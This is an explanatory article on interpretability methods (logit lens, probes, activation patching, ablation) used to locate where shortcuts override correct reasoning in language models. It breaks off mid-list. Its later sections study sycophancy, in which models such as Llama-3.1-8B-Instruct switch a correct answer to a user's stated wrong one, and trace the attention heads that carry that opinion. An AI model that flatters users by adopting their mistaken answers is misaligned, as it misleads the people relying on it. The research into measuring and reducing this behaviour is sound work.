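# Where in a neural network shortcuts override correct reasoning

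## Shortcuts, layers and the methods that locate a behaviour

A neural network can hold the information it needs to answer a question correctly and still answer incorrectly, because some other feature of the input determines the output. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*. They asked the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a multiple-choice science question, and it correctly chose (D), helium. When they added a sentence from the user to the same question, "I believe the answer is (B)", the model chose (B), hydrogen.

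A network of this kind works in layers, successive processing steps that each build on the one before. We can therefore ask at which layer the user's sentence took effect, and whether the network's state already favoured helium by then. Researchers have asked similar questions about other cues that mislead models, such as a familiar name, the last number in a problem or a memorised result. The answers depend a good deal on the method used, and each method has its own sources of error.

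### Shortcuts and competent computation

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. For looking inside a network, it is more useful to define a shortcut slightly more narrowly, as a rule that gives the right answer on many familiar inputs by using a feature that does not determine the answer. Competent computation uses the information that does determine the answer, so it still works when the shortcut feature changes. Agreeing with the user is a shortcut by this definition if users who state an answer are mostly right. When a user is wrong, this shortcut leads to sycophancy, in which the model changes an otherwise correct answer to agree with the user.

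On most inputs a shortcut and correct reasoning give the same output, so ordinary accuracy does not distinguish them. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained the language model GPT-2 to classify film reviews in which they had planted actors' names that correlated with positive or negative sentiment. On positive reviews with their original names, the model's accuracy was 84%. It rose to 97% when the text contained a "positive" name and fell to 54% when it contained a "negative" one. Tests with only "positive" names would have made the model look better at reading reviews. The shortcut and correct reasoning give different outputs only on conflict inputs, where the cue points to one answer and the relevant information to another.

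A conflict input also needs controls. A wrong answer proves little if the model could not have answered the question anyway, so Chen and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the opinion. They also removed the opinion and swapped the letters for helium and hydrogen. The model again changed its answer from (D) to (B), which was now correct because (B) stood for helium. The same change of letter can therefore come from a shortcut or from correct reasoning.

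Eshuijs and colleagues expected shortcuts to depend on isolated tokens and proper classification to use the whole text. This is often a fair description but would be a poor definition, because the right answer can depend on a single "not", and a shortcut can use a property of the whole text, such as its length.

### How a transformer arrives at an answer

Modern language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. "Colosseum" takes four of them in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer then adds something to that vector. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

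$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention part has made its addition. (They leave out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, for simplicity.)

The attention part consists of several attention heads in parallel. Each head moves information to the current token position from earlier positions, never later ones. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately and often supplies stored facts. In the helium question, the model produces its answer from the last position in the prompt, and the user's "(B)" is at an earlier one. The user's opinion can therefore change the answer only if attention heads carry information about it to the last position, directly or through positions in between.

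After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits: $P(a)/P(b) = e^{\,\mathrm{logit}(a)-\mathrm{logit}(b)}$. A difference of 4 makes one token about 55 times as probable as the other.

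Most researchers measure effects as logit differences rather than probabilities. The residual stream is a sum, so the components' contributions to a logit difference roughly add up, while their effects on probability do not. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a component which adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

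### Reading a state: the logit lens and probes

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last. This gives a ranking of possible next tokens at each layer. In Chen and colleagues' four-option questions, every option stayed near chance (25%) up to layer 16. After that, the correct option rose if the prompt contained no user opinion, and the user's preferred option rose if it did. A result like this shows that the state at a given layer already favours an answer in a form the unembedding can decode.

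The lens doesn't detect signals that the network has not yet turned into a preference for a particular token. For example, the network may already have marked an option as the one this user prefers without yet favouring the token "B". The lens also doesn't show whether an early prediction affects the final answer, since later layers can overwrite a token that leads at layer 10. For some models it hardly works at all. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, two openly available models, the top token in more than half the layers was often just the input token.

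Their remedy, the tuned lens, first passes each layer's state through a learned linear map plus a constant, trained to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final output. This changes the layers at which steps seem to appear. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a small model completes a phrase by going from "best" to "worst". The relevant steps appear only at layers 9 to 11 under the raw lens, but are legible from layer 3 under the tuned lens.

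It is unclear which lens gives the more accurate reading. The raw lens gives inaccurate readings of middle layers that represent things in a different format from the last layer. The tuned lens is trained to predict the final output, and Barez and colleagues report that it can skip intermediate steps in doing so. Any claim that an answer "appears at layer 17" is therefore relative to the lens used.

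A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as which option is correct, from a network's internal state. Researchers collect states from many inputs, label each with the property, fit the classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it, because the later layers' computations may not depend on it. Suppose a probe finds the correct answer in the middle layers of a run that ends in the shortcut answer. The probe alone cannot show whether the network worked out the correct answer and a later step overrode it, or whether the network never used that information.

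A flexible enough probe can also compute the property itself from other information in the state, or fit noise. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using simple probes and comparing them with a probe trained on random labels. A score of 90% means little if the probe trained on random labels reaches 85%. If a simple probe fails, the information may still be there in a form it cannot read. A stricter test removes the direction the probe found from the state and checks whether the model's output changes. The output may stay the same even when the model uses the information, because the network may hold a second copy.

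### Changing a state: activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a state matters by replacing it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs of the model, which for the helium question would go like this:

1. Run the model on the plain question and save its internal states. It answers (D).
2. Run it on the question with the user's opinion added. It answers (B).
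3. Run the second prompt again, but at one layer and one token position overwrite the state with the one saved from the first run. Let the remaining layers proceed as usual.

If the answer returns to (D), the overwritten state contained something that had changed it to (B). Repeating the third run for every layer gives a curve of this effect across depth.

The informative part of the curve is where it starts to rise from zero. A patch that replaces the whole residual stream at the last position has no effect at a very early layer, because the user's opinion has not yet reached that position, and later attention heads will copy it there from the user's sentence anyway. At the very last layer, the same patch restores (D) completely, because the final state contains the sum of everything upstream. Full recovery at layer 30 therefore does not show that layer 30 did anything.

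Researchers can also patch a single head or MLP. This still changes the input of every later component, so they cannot tell whether a head writes the answer itself or acts through another head. Path patching separates these cases by sending the patched state to only one chosen downstream component. Eshuijs and colleagues used it first to find heads that act directly on the label and then to find the MLPs that feed those heads.

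The direction of copying also matters. Copying a state from the plain run into the run with the opinion tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the correct answer, while copying the other way tests whether the plain state is necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can disagree. For example, if either of two heads is enough to deliver the opinion, replacing one head's state in the opinion run with its plain state leaves the other to deliver the opinion, so neither head seems to matter. But inserting either head's opinion state into the plain run flips the answer, which shows that both matter.

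Patching most often goes wrong by moving more than the intended signal. The prompt with the opinion is also longer and mentions the letter B one more time. If the state encodes those differences, the patch transfers them too, so the choice of comparison prompt determines what the experiment traces. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, replacing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" shows where the model processes the landmark, while replacing it with the same words in Italian shows where the model processes the language.

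The choice of how to alter the input can even change which layers look important. Zhang and Nanda repeated a well-known experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. When they added random noise to the subject's name, the effect of patching the MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16, but the peak almost disappeared when they used another subject's name instead. Across their variants, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a replacement name.

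Patching can also produce internal states that no ordinary input would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that common interventions often do this. Some of these departures are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Others cause the network to produce the expected answer through pathways that are inactive in normal use.

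Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models to test how much this matters. Methods that use optimisation to find the best patch readily found these pathways, and on one task 81–100% of the successes of such a search ran mainly through a planted pathway. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on abnormal activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share reached about 30% on one task when the experimenters barred the search from the directions the model normally uses. These results suggest that a plain swap between similar prompts is fairly low-risk and that an optimised patch is riskier. However, the check for abnormal activity detects only individual units outside their normal range, so it could miss an unusual combination of normal values.

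### A scale for recovery

Comparing layers requires a common scale. Let LD be the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the shortcut answer. Call the run without the cue "plain" and the run with it "target". The usual measure is then

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{target}}}{LD_{\text{plain}} - LD_{\text{target}}}.$$

Suppose LD is +4 in the plain run, −2 in the target run and +1 after patching. Recovery is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch has closed half the gap, but the correct answer is already about 2.7 times as probable as the shortcut answer. The answer flips where LD is 0, which here is a recovery of 0.33. If LD in the target run were −6, the answer would flip at a recovery of 0.6. Recovery is therefore a different quantity from the share of answers that flip, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues that a measure based on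 logit differences is the better guide to a patch's success.

In the same example, a patch that only disrupts the computation, leaving the two answers with equal logits, also brings LD to 0. Recovery is then 0.33, although the patch has restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately, to see whether the correct answer's logit has risen or only the wrong answer's has fallen. Barez and colleagues note that recovery can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, and that it becomes erratic when the plain and target runs hardly differ.

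### Switching a component off: ablation

Ablation switches a component off by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, so it needs no second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since zero is an arbitrary value for the later layers. If the shortcut answer disappears, the network needed that component to produce it.

Switching off, or ablating, a component removes everything it does, so a model that no longer agrees with its user may also have lost the ability to answer questions. A convincing ablation therefore makes shortcut answers rarer while accuracy on inputs without the cue stays about the same. Chen and colleagues measured both. Barez and colleagues add another control by ablating an equal number of randomly chosen components.

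Ablation can also understate a component's role. In some models, backup heads that are normally inactive take over when a main head is ablated. In one experiment that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, this compensation offset about 70% of the ablation's effect, leaving only 30% visible.

### What "where" can mean

A claim about where a shortcut sits in a network can mean several things, and these can point to different layers.

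"Where" can mean the place where the network stores the cue. The user's "(B)" is in the residual stream at its own position from the start, and a probe could find it there. If the cue is an actor's name, the association between name and label is in weights that training has changed. Knowing either location does not tell us when the cue begins to affect an answer.

The entry layer is the earliest layer at which patching shows that the shortcut signal affects the answer. It depends on which token position is patched, usually the last one, where the answer takes shape. Patching the user's own words would have an effect from the first layer. The entry layer also depends on how far recovery must rise above zero to count as an effect, because recovery often rises gradually across layers.

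The answer layer is the layer from which the logit lens shows the answer the model will give, right or wrong. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Chen and colleagues found that recovery began to rise around layer 12, but the lens showed the answer only from layer 17. If they had used only the lens, they would have placed the user's influence about five layers too late.

Finally, "where" can mean the layer at which an intervention works best. To make a model refuse more or fewer requests, for example, researchers have added a vector to its residual stream. They tried many layers and positions and kept the combination that performed best. Success at a layer shows that it is a good place to intervene, but the behaviour may arise earlier or in several places at once. Barez and colleagues also caution that a component with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

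Models have different numbers of layers, so comparisons between them use relative depth, the layer number divided by the total number of layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the entry layer for a user's opinion is layer 12 (relative depth 0.38) and the answer layer is layer 17 (0.53). Experiments are needed to determine whether other models perform the same steps at the same relative depths.

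Papers number layers in two ways. Chen and colleagues count from 0 to 31, and Eshuijs and colleagues also count from 0, so their "head 11.2", head 2 of layer 11, is in the last layer of the 12-layer GPT-2. Barez and colleagues count from 1 and reserve 0 for the input vectors, so they would call the same layer 12. The choice shifts a layer's relative depth by 0.03 in a 32-layer network and by 0.08 in a 12-layer one. Some papers also record the residual stream as it enters a layer and others as it leaves, so two papers whose layer numbers differ by one may be describing the same point in the network.

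## Copying wrong labels from the examples in a prompt

A language model can pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. If the labels on those examples are wrong, the model often gives wrong labels too. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked for the layer at which this happens, and researchers who later studied misleading examples have built on their work or disputed it. The models they tested are now old. The clearest results came from GPT-J, released in 2021, and the newest model was Llama-2-7B, released in 2023.

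The researchers tested eleven models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, three of them instruction-tuned. The tasks came from 14 text-classification datasets on subjects such as sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase and news topics. Each prompt contained up to 40 labelled examples (20 for GPT2-XL, which has a shorter context), followed by a text to classify. The researchers compared prompts with correct labels to prompts with permuted labels. In a sentiment task, for example, they permuted the labels by marking every positive review "negative" and every negative review "positive".

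Models often favor one label regardless of the text. To correct for this in two-label tasks, the researchers counted an answer as right if the correct label's probability was above that label's median across the dataset. By this measure, GPT-J was 28 percentage points less accurate with 40 permuted examples than with 40 correct ones, while random labels reduced its accuracy by 15 points. On tasks with more than two labels, permuted examples roughly doubled how often GPT-J chose the wrong label that matched the permutation, so it was following the pattern rather than guessing.

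### The critical layer

The researchers then read the model's answer at every layer with the logit lens. In early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the labels in the prompt were correct or permuted. From what they call the critical layer onward, accuracy kept rising with correct labels but fell with permuted ones.

In GPT-J the split came about halfway through the network, between layers 13 and 14, on all but two datasets. In Llama-2-7B it came at layers 13 to 17 (relative depth 0.41 to 0.53), and in Pythia-6.9B at layer 9 (0.28). The layer was fairly stable across datasets for a given model, but its relative depth differed between models.

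Halawi and colleagues call the later decline "overthinking", because an answer read partway through the network was often better than the final one. With permuted labels, GPT-J's answer after layer 16 was more accurate than its final answer on all but one dataset. Llama-2-7B's answer after layer 19 was more accurate than its final answer on all 14 datasets.

The critical layer is closer to an answer layer than to an entry layer. It is where the effect of the wrong labels becomes visible through the lens (formally, where the accuracy gap reaches half its final size), but the information may have arrived earlier, as it did in the helium example.

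The effect also depends somewhat on wording. Of the 15 prompt formats tested on one sentiment dataset, ten showed the rise and fall, four did not, and one gave poor results even with correct labels.

### Removing the late layers

A lens reading cannot show which components cause the decline, so the researchers zeroed parts of the late layers and measured accuracy again. The late layers were those after layer 16 in GPT-J, 30 in GPT2-XL and 32 in GPT-NeoX. The table gives average calibrated accuracy in per cent, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

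| Model | Labels in prompt | Full model | Late layers zeroed | Late attention heads zeroed | Late MLPs zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | permuted | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-J | correct | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT2-XL | permuted | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT2-XL | correct | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | permuted | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | correct | 61.7 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

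In GPT-J, zeroing only the late attention heads gives almost all of the gain from zeroing the late layers entirely, while zeroing only the MLPs gives almost none. This makes sense if the late layers' errors come from information in the example labels, because only attention heads can bring in information from earlier in the prompt. When the labels are correct, zeroing the late layers lowers GPT-J's score by about 1.5 points.

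GPT-NeoX does not fit this pattern. Its gain of 0.9 points is smaller than the standard error, zeroing its late heads slightly lowers accuracy, and zeroing its late layers helps about as much with correct labels as with wrong ones. All eleven models showed the split under the lens, but the evidence for the causal claim about late attention heads comes mostly from GPT-J, with weaker support from GPT2-XL.

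The choice of cut may explain part of this. In the instruction-tuned GPT-NeoX, the curves split at layers 10 to 13, so a cut after layer 32 leaves many of the suspect layers running. The base model cut after layer 27 did better than the full version on 14 of 16 datasets, including two toy tasks. But Halawi and colleagues report cuts that beat the full model at depths ranging from layer 5 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B to layer 36 of 48 in GPT2-XL. If the cut has to be chosen separately for each model, an improvement is easier to find.

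### False induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If "A B" appeared earlier and the current token is "A", the head looks back to "B" and makes it more likely as the next token. Halawi and colleagues looked for a variant that copies wrong labels, which they call a false induction head. It has three properties:

- It attends mainly to the labels of earlier examples.
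- It attends specifically to labels that follow inputs of the same class as the current one.
- It raises the probability of the labels it attends to.

Suppose the examples label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport". When the model reaches "beet", such a head attends to those three labels and promotes "sport".

A score for each head $h$ captures the first two properties. Let $a_i$ be the attention that the head pays from the current input to the label of example $i$, $c_i$ the class of that example, $c$ the class of the current input, and $L$ the number of labels. Then

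$$\mathrm{PM}^h = \sum_{i:\,c_i = c} a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i:\,c_i \neq c} a_i .$$

If the classes are balanced, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all the labels scores zero. In the plotted models, the scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layers.

The researchers picked the five GPT-J heads with the highest scores on a toy task (sorting words into plants, sports and animals), zeroed them, and tested the model on the 14 real datasets. The accuracy gap between correct and permuted prompts shrank by 38.9% on average, while accuracy with correct labels fell by only 1.3 points. Zeroing five random heads had little effect. The five heads also had the third property, since on the toy task they raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the right one's, against an average of −0.04 for random sets of heads.

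Heads chosen on a toy task also matter for film reviews and news topics, which is impressive. Still, zeroing them left about three fifths of the gap. Halawi and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some components, or that zeroing heads may itself have harmed the model.

### Does the model know the answer midway?

Halawi and colleagues started from the conjecture that the model "knows" the right answer but outputs the wrong one. Their results support only a weak version of this. With permuted labels, removing GPT-J's late layers recovers about 10 of the 28 points of accuracy lost. The resulting 47.7% accuracy is an average over datasets, several of which have only two labels, so guessing would score 50% on those.

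Other work also gives reasons to distrust answers read from early layers. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) reports that models are often overconfident in wrong answers in their earlier layers, so it takes answers only from layer 16 onwards in 32-layer models. It also found that the models had memorised existing datasets during training. Some of the accuracy at middle layers on public datasets could therefore come from recall.

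A deeper problem is that it can be unclear which answer is right. A prompt with 40 examples in which every positive review is labelled "negative" can reasonably be read as an instruction to swap the labels. Under that reading, the late layers replace a wrong answer with the right one.

Halawi and colleagues tested this by replacing "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on one dataset. They argue that if the model were simply learning a relabelling, the lens should give the same curves. The curves differed. Accuracy still declined in late layers, but the answer read midway through the network was no better than chance. This shows that the meaning of the label words matters, but not that the model is wrong to follow the examples, because a network that starts from the usual meaning of "positive" and then learns the mapping in the prompt would give the same result.

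Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied a case where the task is to follow "false" examples. Their prompts contained sums such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and the intended answer to 3+3 was 7. Gemma-2-9B got 86% of such problems right after 16 examples. The researchers then replaced the outputs of six attention heads with those from a run on ordinary sums. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads changed little.

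In Llama-2-7B, the corresponding heads are in layers 29 to 31 of 32. Late heads can therefore change an ordinary answer to an unusual one because the examples require it, so a late change of answer does not by itself indicate an error.

The opposite case is a prompt in which one example is wrong and the rest are right. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) tested Qwen3 and Llama-3 models on such prompts in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*. A single wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average across their experiments, and by up to 58. In one task, the model had to infer an arithmetic operator from the examples, and without them it did no better than chance. When Qwen3-4B switched from a right answer to a wrong one on this task, the wrong answer followed the corrupted example 81% of the time, even though the other examples supported the right answer.

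Here, probes found both the correct and the corrupted rule in early to middle layers, but the logit lens showed almost no support for either until the late layers, where support for both rose together. The late layers therefore had no earlier correct answer to override. A correct answer may appear and then be overridden only on tasks that the model can already do without examples.

Jiao and colleagues also removed attention heads, with modest results. Ablating eight heads that attend unevenly to the examples and react strongly to corruption improved Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 11% in relative terms, but ablating only the top five had no effect. No set they tried improved Qwen3-4B's accuracy by more than 2%.

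### Label copying in newer models

*The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) reports that older models such as Llama 2 behave differently from the latest ones when answers come from an intermediate layer, so the 2023 curves may not hold for newer models. The closest replication in newer models is Liu's *In-Context Fixation* (2026). Liu gave six models eight examples that all had the same label, such as "cat", and then a description of a dog. Accuracy was at most 12%, compared with 51–86% when the labels were balanced. In the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, the lens favoured "dog" almost every time at layers 9 to 11 but never by layer 14.

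This lens result may not show a correct answer being overridden, because it covers only descriptions of dogs. (Liu also reversed the labels and found the same collapse in the model's final answers on descriptions of cats.) A lens that favoured "dog" over "cat" at those layers for any input would also score near 100%. Such a bias is a real possibility, since the reading also fell with balanced labels, to 49%. The calibration that Halawi and colleagues used would have removed that bias.

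Liu's patching results don't depend on the lens. In Pythia-1B, replacing the attention outputs of layers 7, 10 and 11 with those from a run with correct labels recovered 98% of the lost probability of "dog". Four heads were enough to recover 88%. Yet zeroing the heads that contributed most directly to the wrong label did not make the model copy it less, which suggests that other heads can take over.

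Researchers have also revised their view of induction heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied 12 models and compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact description of the task. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the main function-vector heads harmed in-context learning about as little as removing random heads. However, Yin and Steinhardt identified induction heads by exact repeats of random tokens, whereas Halawi and colleagues selected heads that match the class of an example, so the two studies could have examined different heads.

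*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such class-matching heads, in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. In Qwen3-4B, heads in layers 10 to 23 of 36 first write the class of each example into the residual stream at its label. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers then find the labels whose class matches the current input and copy them. The readers fit the description of false induction heads, but the copying is spread over far more than five heads. Removing twenty readers halved the odds of the right label relative to the other one, while removing any single reader had little effect.

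The same study separates following the examples from following the meaning of the labels. Gao and Gao ran each prompt with natural word labels and again with the two words exchanged, and measured the margin, the log-probability of the label that the examples call for minus that of the other. If $R$ is the part that follows the examples and $P$ the part that follows word meaning, then

$$\text{margin}_{\text{natural}} = R + P, \qquad \text{margin}_{\text{exchanged}} = R - P.$$

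In Qwen3-4B, $R$ was 2.87 and $P$ was 2.52, so the two nearly cancelled when the labels were exchanged. The readers carried much of $R$, while most of $P$ came from elsewhere. Gao and Gao conclude that word meaning also enters through the late layers. This suggests that two influences compete in those layers, rather than that late heads overwrite a finished answer.

Across four Qwen3 models, the exchanged-label margin rose from −0.03 at 0.6 billion parameters to 1.05 at 8 billion, so the larger model followed the examples more. When the margin is near zero, the choice of task could decide whether a model adopts inverted labels. This may help to explain why *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models cannot adopt them, while *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that models of 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters can.

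The reader heads also copy labels when the labels are invented words such as "foo" and "bar". Copying from a matching example is then the only way to answer correctly, so it counts as competent computation under the definition used here. Halawi and colleagues used accuracy with correct labels as their control, which would not reveal the loss of this ability because the model can still answer from the meaning of the words. A fairer test of removing these heads would include prompts with arbitrary labels.

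## Agreeing with a mistaken user

A user can often change a model's answer by stating a wrong opinion in one sentence, even though this doesn't set a pattern for the model to continue, as misleading examples do. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on seven models of about 7 billion parameters. The researchers used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and put a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" before each question. The sentence always named a wrong option, picked at random. On average the models gave the user's answer 63.7% of the time, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%.

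These figures include questions that a model would have got wrong anyway, where taking the user's suggestion barely lowers its accuracy. Chen and colleagues, who supplied the helium example, counted only questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly both before and after the options' letters or texts were swapped. At least one of the three possible wrong opinions from the user changed the model's answer on 32.8% of these questions.

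Wang and colleagues also varied who held the opinion. Each model agreed with self-described beginners, intermediates and experts at almost the same rate, within 4.4 points. The researchers conclude that models do not represent authority, but some of their other results suggest otherwise. When the prompt attributed the opinion to a third person, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct agreed with a beginner 24% of the time and with an expert 35% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed a similar difference. Across all seven models, agreement was 13.6 points higher on average when the user spoke in the first person.

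### A preference that turns late

To find the layer at which the opinion takes effect, Wang and colleagues read the logits of the four options at every layer with the logit lens. They then rescaled them into a "decision score" for each option $x$:

$$DS(x) = \frac{l_x - l_{\text{low}}}{l_{\text{high}} - l_{\text{low}}},$$

where $l_x$ is the option's own logit, and $l_{\text{low}}$ and $l_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest of the four. (A tiny constant in the denominator, left out here, prevents division by zero.) The option with the highest logit scores 1 and the one with the lowest scores 0.

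In layers 1 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neither the correct option nor the user's option stood out. Results for prompts with and without the user's opinion diverged at layers 16 to 19, and from about layer 19, the user's option was ahead of the correct one when the prompt included the opinion. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the shift to the user's option came at about layer 22 of 28.

The decision score shows the order of the options better than the strength of the preference. If the four logits are 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13, the last option scores 1 and the first scores 0, even though the softmax gives each option a probability of about 25%.

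A second measure compares the lens's full distribution over next tokens without the opinion, $P$, and with it, $Q$. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions are identical. It stayed close to zero through the early and middle layers and then rose sharply. For Llama, the paper puts the peak near layer 23 in one passage and at layer 32 in another. Because the divergence peaks after the decision score turns, Wang and colleagues infer two stages, a shift in preference followed by a deeper change in representation. But both measures come from the same lens. Predictions usually become more confident with depth, and the same disagreement between two runs gives a larger divergence when each run is more confident, so the later peak need not mark a separate stage.

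The researchers then patched whole states between the two runs at layer 32 in Llama and layer 27 in Qwen. Inserting the state from the opinion run into the plain run raised Llama's agreement with the wrong option to 47%. The reverse patch reduced agreement by 36%. However, layer 32 is Llama's last layer, so a patch there carries over a finished answer regardless of where the sycophancy arose. The 47% is also close to the rate at which Llama agreed with first-person opinions without patching (46–49% when users stated their expertise).

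In Wang and colleagues' curves, when the prompt contains an opinion, the correct option never gains a clear lead at any layer, so the lens shows no earlier correct answer for the late layers to override. They report this pattern themselves, but they also describe the late change as an override of learned knowledge. By contrast, when GPT-J read wrong labels, its answer midway through the network was better than its final one.

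### Separating the opinion from the answer

Chen and colleagues found the same late divergence with the lens. They report that *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) and *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) did too. But the lens could have missed an opinion that reached the last position several layers earlier in another form.

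Patching can detect such a signal, but the result is ambiguous if the only runs are the plain one and the one Chen and colleagues call "deceptive", which includes the user's opinion. If patching a head restores (D), helium, that head may carry the user's opinion, or it may write the letter of whichever option the model has chosen.

The label-swapped run helps separate these possibilities. In that run, helium and hydrogen exchange letters and the user states no opinion, but the answer still moves from (D) to (B). A component that writes the chosen letter should therefore matter in both the deceptive and label-swapped runs, while a component that carries the user's opinion should matter only in the deceptive one.

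Chen and colleagues started from 2,476 MMLU questions in science, medicine and engineering, excluding subjects that mainly need multi-step calculation. They patched the state at the last position from the plain run into each of the other runs, one layer at a time. In the label-swapped run, recovery stayed near zero up to layer 16 and jumped at layer 17. In the deceptive run, recovery began to rise around layer 12. So for about five layers, the last position holds something that will move the answer to (B) but plays no part in the ordinary choice of a letter.

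Any cut-off for recovery between 0.050 and 0.131 places the jump in the label-swapped run at the same layer. By this criterion, answers start to form at layer 18 of 32 in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 (relative depth 0.56) and at layer 28 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B-it (relative depth 0.67). In both models, the opinion again arrives at an earlier layer.

Whether or not the user states an opinion, the late layers seem to select an answer and write it in a form the unembedding can decode. A stated opinion is already present when these layers begin, and it changes which answer they select. An intervention on the late layers would act after the opinion had arrived and would risk disrupting computation the model needs for every answer.

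The label swap does not control for the extra sentence or the extra "(B)" in the deceptive prompt. In later tests, Chen and colleagues avoided repeating the letter by having the user describe the answer without naming it.

### The heads that carry the opinion

Chen and colleagues next patched each of Llama's 1,024 heads separately to find the ones that bring the opinion to the last position. This gave every head two recovery scores, one from the deceptive run and one from the label-swapped run. The two scores correlated strongly among heads at layer 17 and beyond (r = 0.85). These heads, which the researchers call answer retrieval heads, move the answer whatever caused the change. The correlation was only 0.26 among earlier heads, but some of these, called opinion heads, had a strong effect only in the deceptive run.

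Probes on the heads' outputs support this division. The strongest opinion heads encoded the user's answer in the deceptive run but did not strongly encode the correct answer in either run. The answer retrieval heads encoded the correct answer in the plain run and the user's answer in the deceptive run. According to Chen and colleagues, Sun and colleagues also found that persuasion redirects answer-selecting heads, but traced the earlier stage only to a band of layers.

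A few heads account for most of the effect in Llama. On questions where the model had always given in, patching the four strongest opinion heads from the plain run reduced agreement from 100% to 13.5%. The signal is more spread out in the other two models. Patching ten heads reduced agreement to 18.6% in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma.

Patching requires a matching prompt, which isn't available in ordinary use, so the researchers also ablated the opinion heads. Removing a single head raised Llama's accuracy on deceptive prompts by up to 44 points and lowered its accuracy on plain prompts by at most 6. Removing several heads eliminated most of the agreement with little loss of accuracy on plain prompts. The researchers removed heads in order, starting with those whose individual removal had best preserved accuracy on both kinds of prompt. This ordering favours a good result, so a test on new questions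 would be a useful check.

These heads might transmit the content of the wrong answer, or only a reference to it, such as "the option this user prefers". To test this, Chen and colleagues paired unrelated trivia questions, each with its own mistaken user, and copied a head's output from one question to the other. Copying the output of an answer retrieval head made the first question's wrong answer much more likely in the second. Copying the output of an opinion head had about a fifth of that effect. A reference would lose its meaning in another prompt, so the weaker effect favours the view that opinion heads transmit a reference. This would also explain why the lens shows nothing at layers 12 to 16.

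The opinion heads responded to much more than one form of words. The researchers repeated the head-by-head patching in three other settings:

- In free-form trivia questions, which have no option letters, the early heads' effects correlated with the original ones at r = 0.85.
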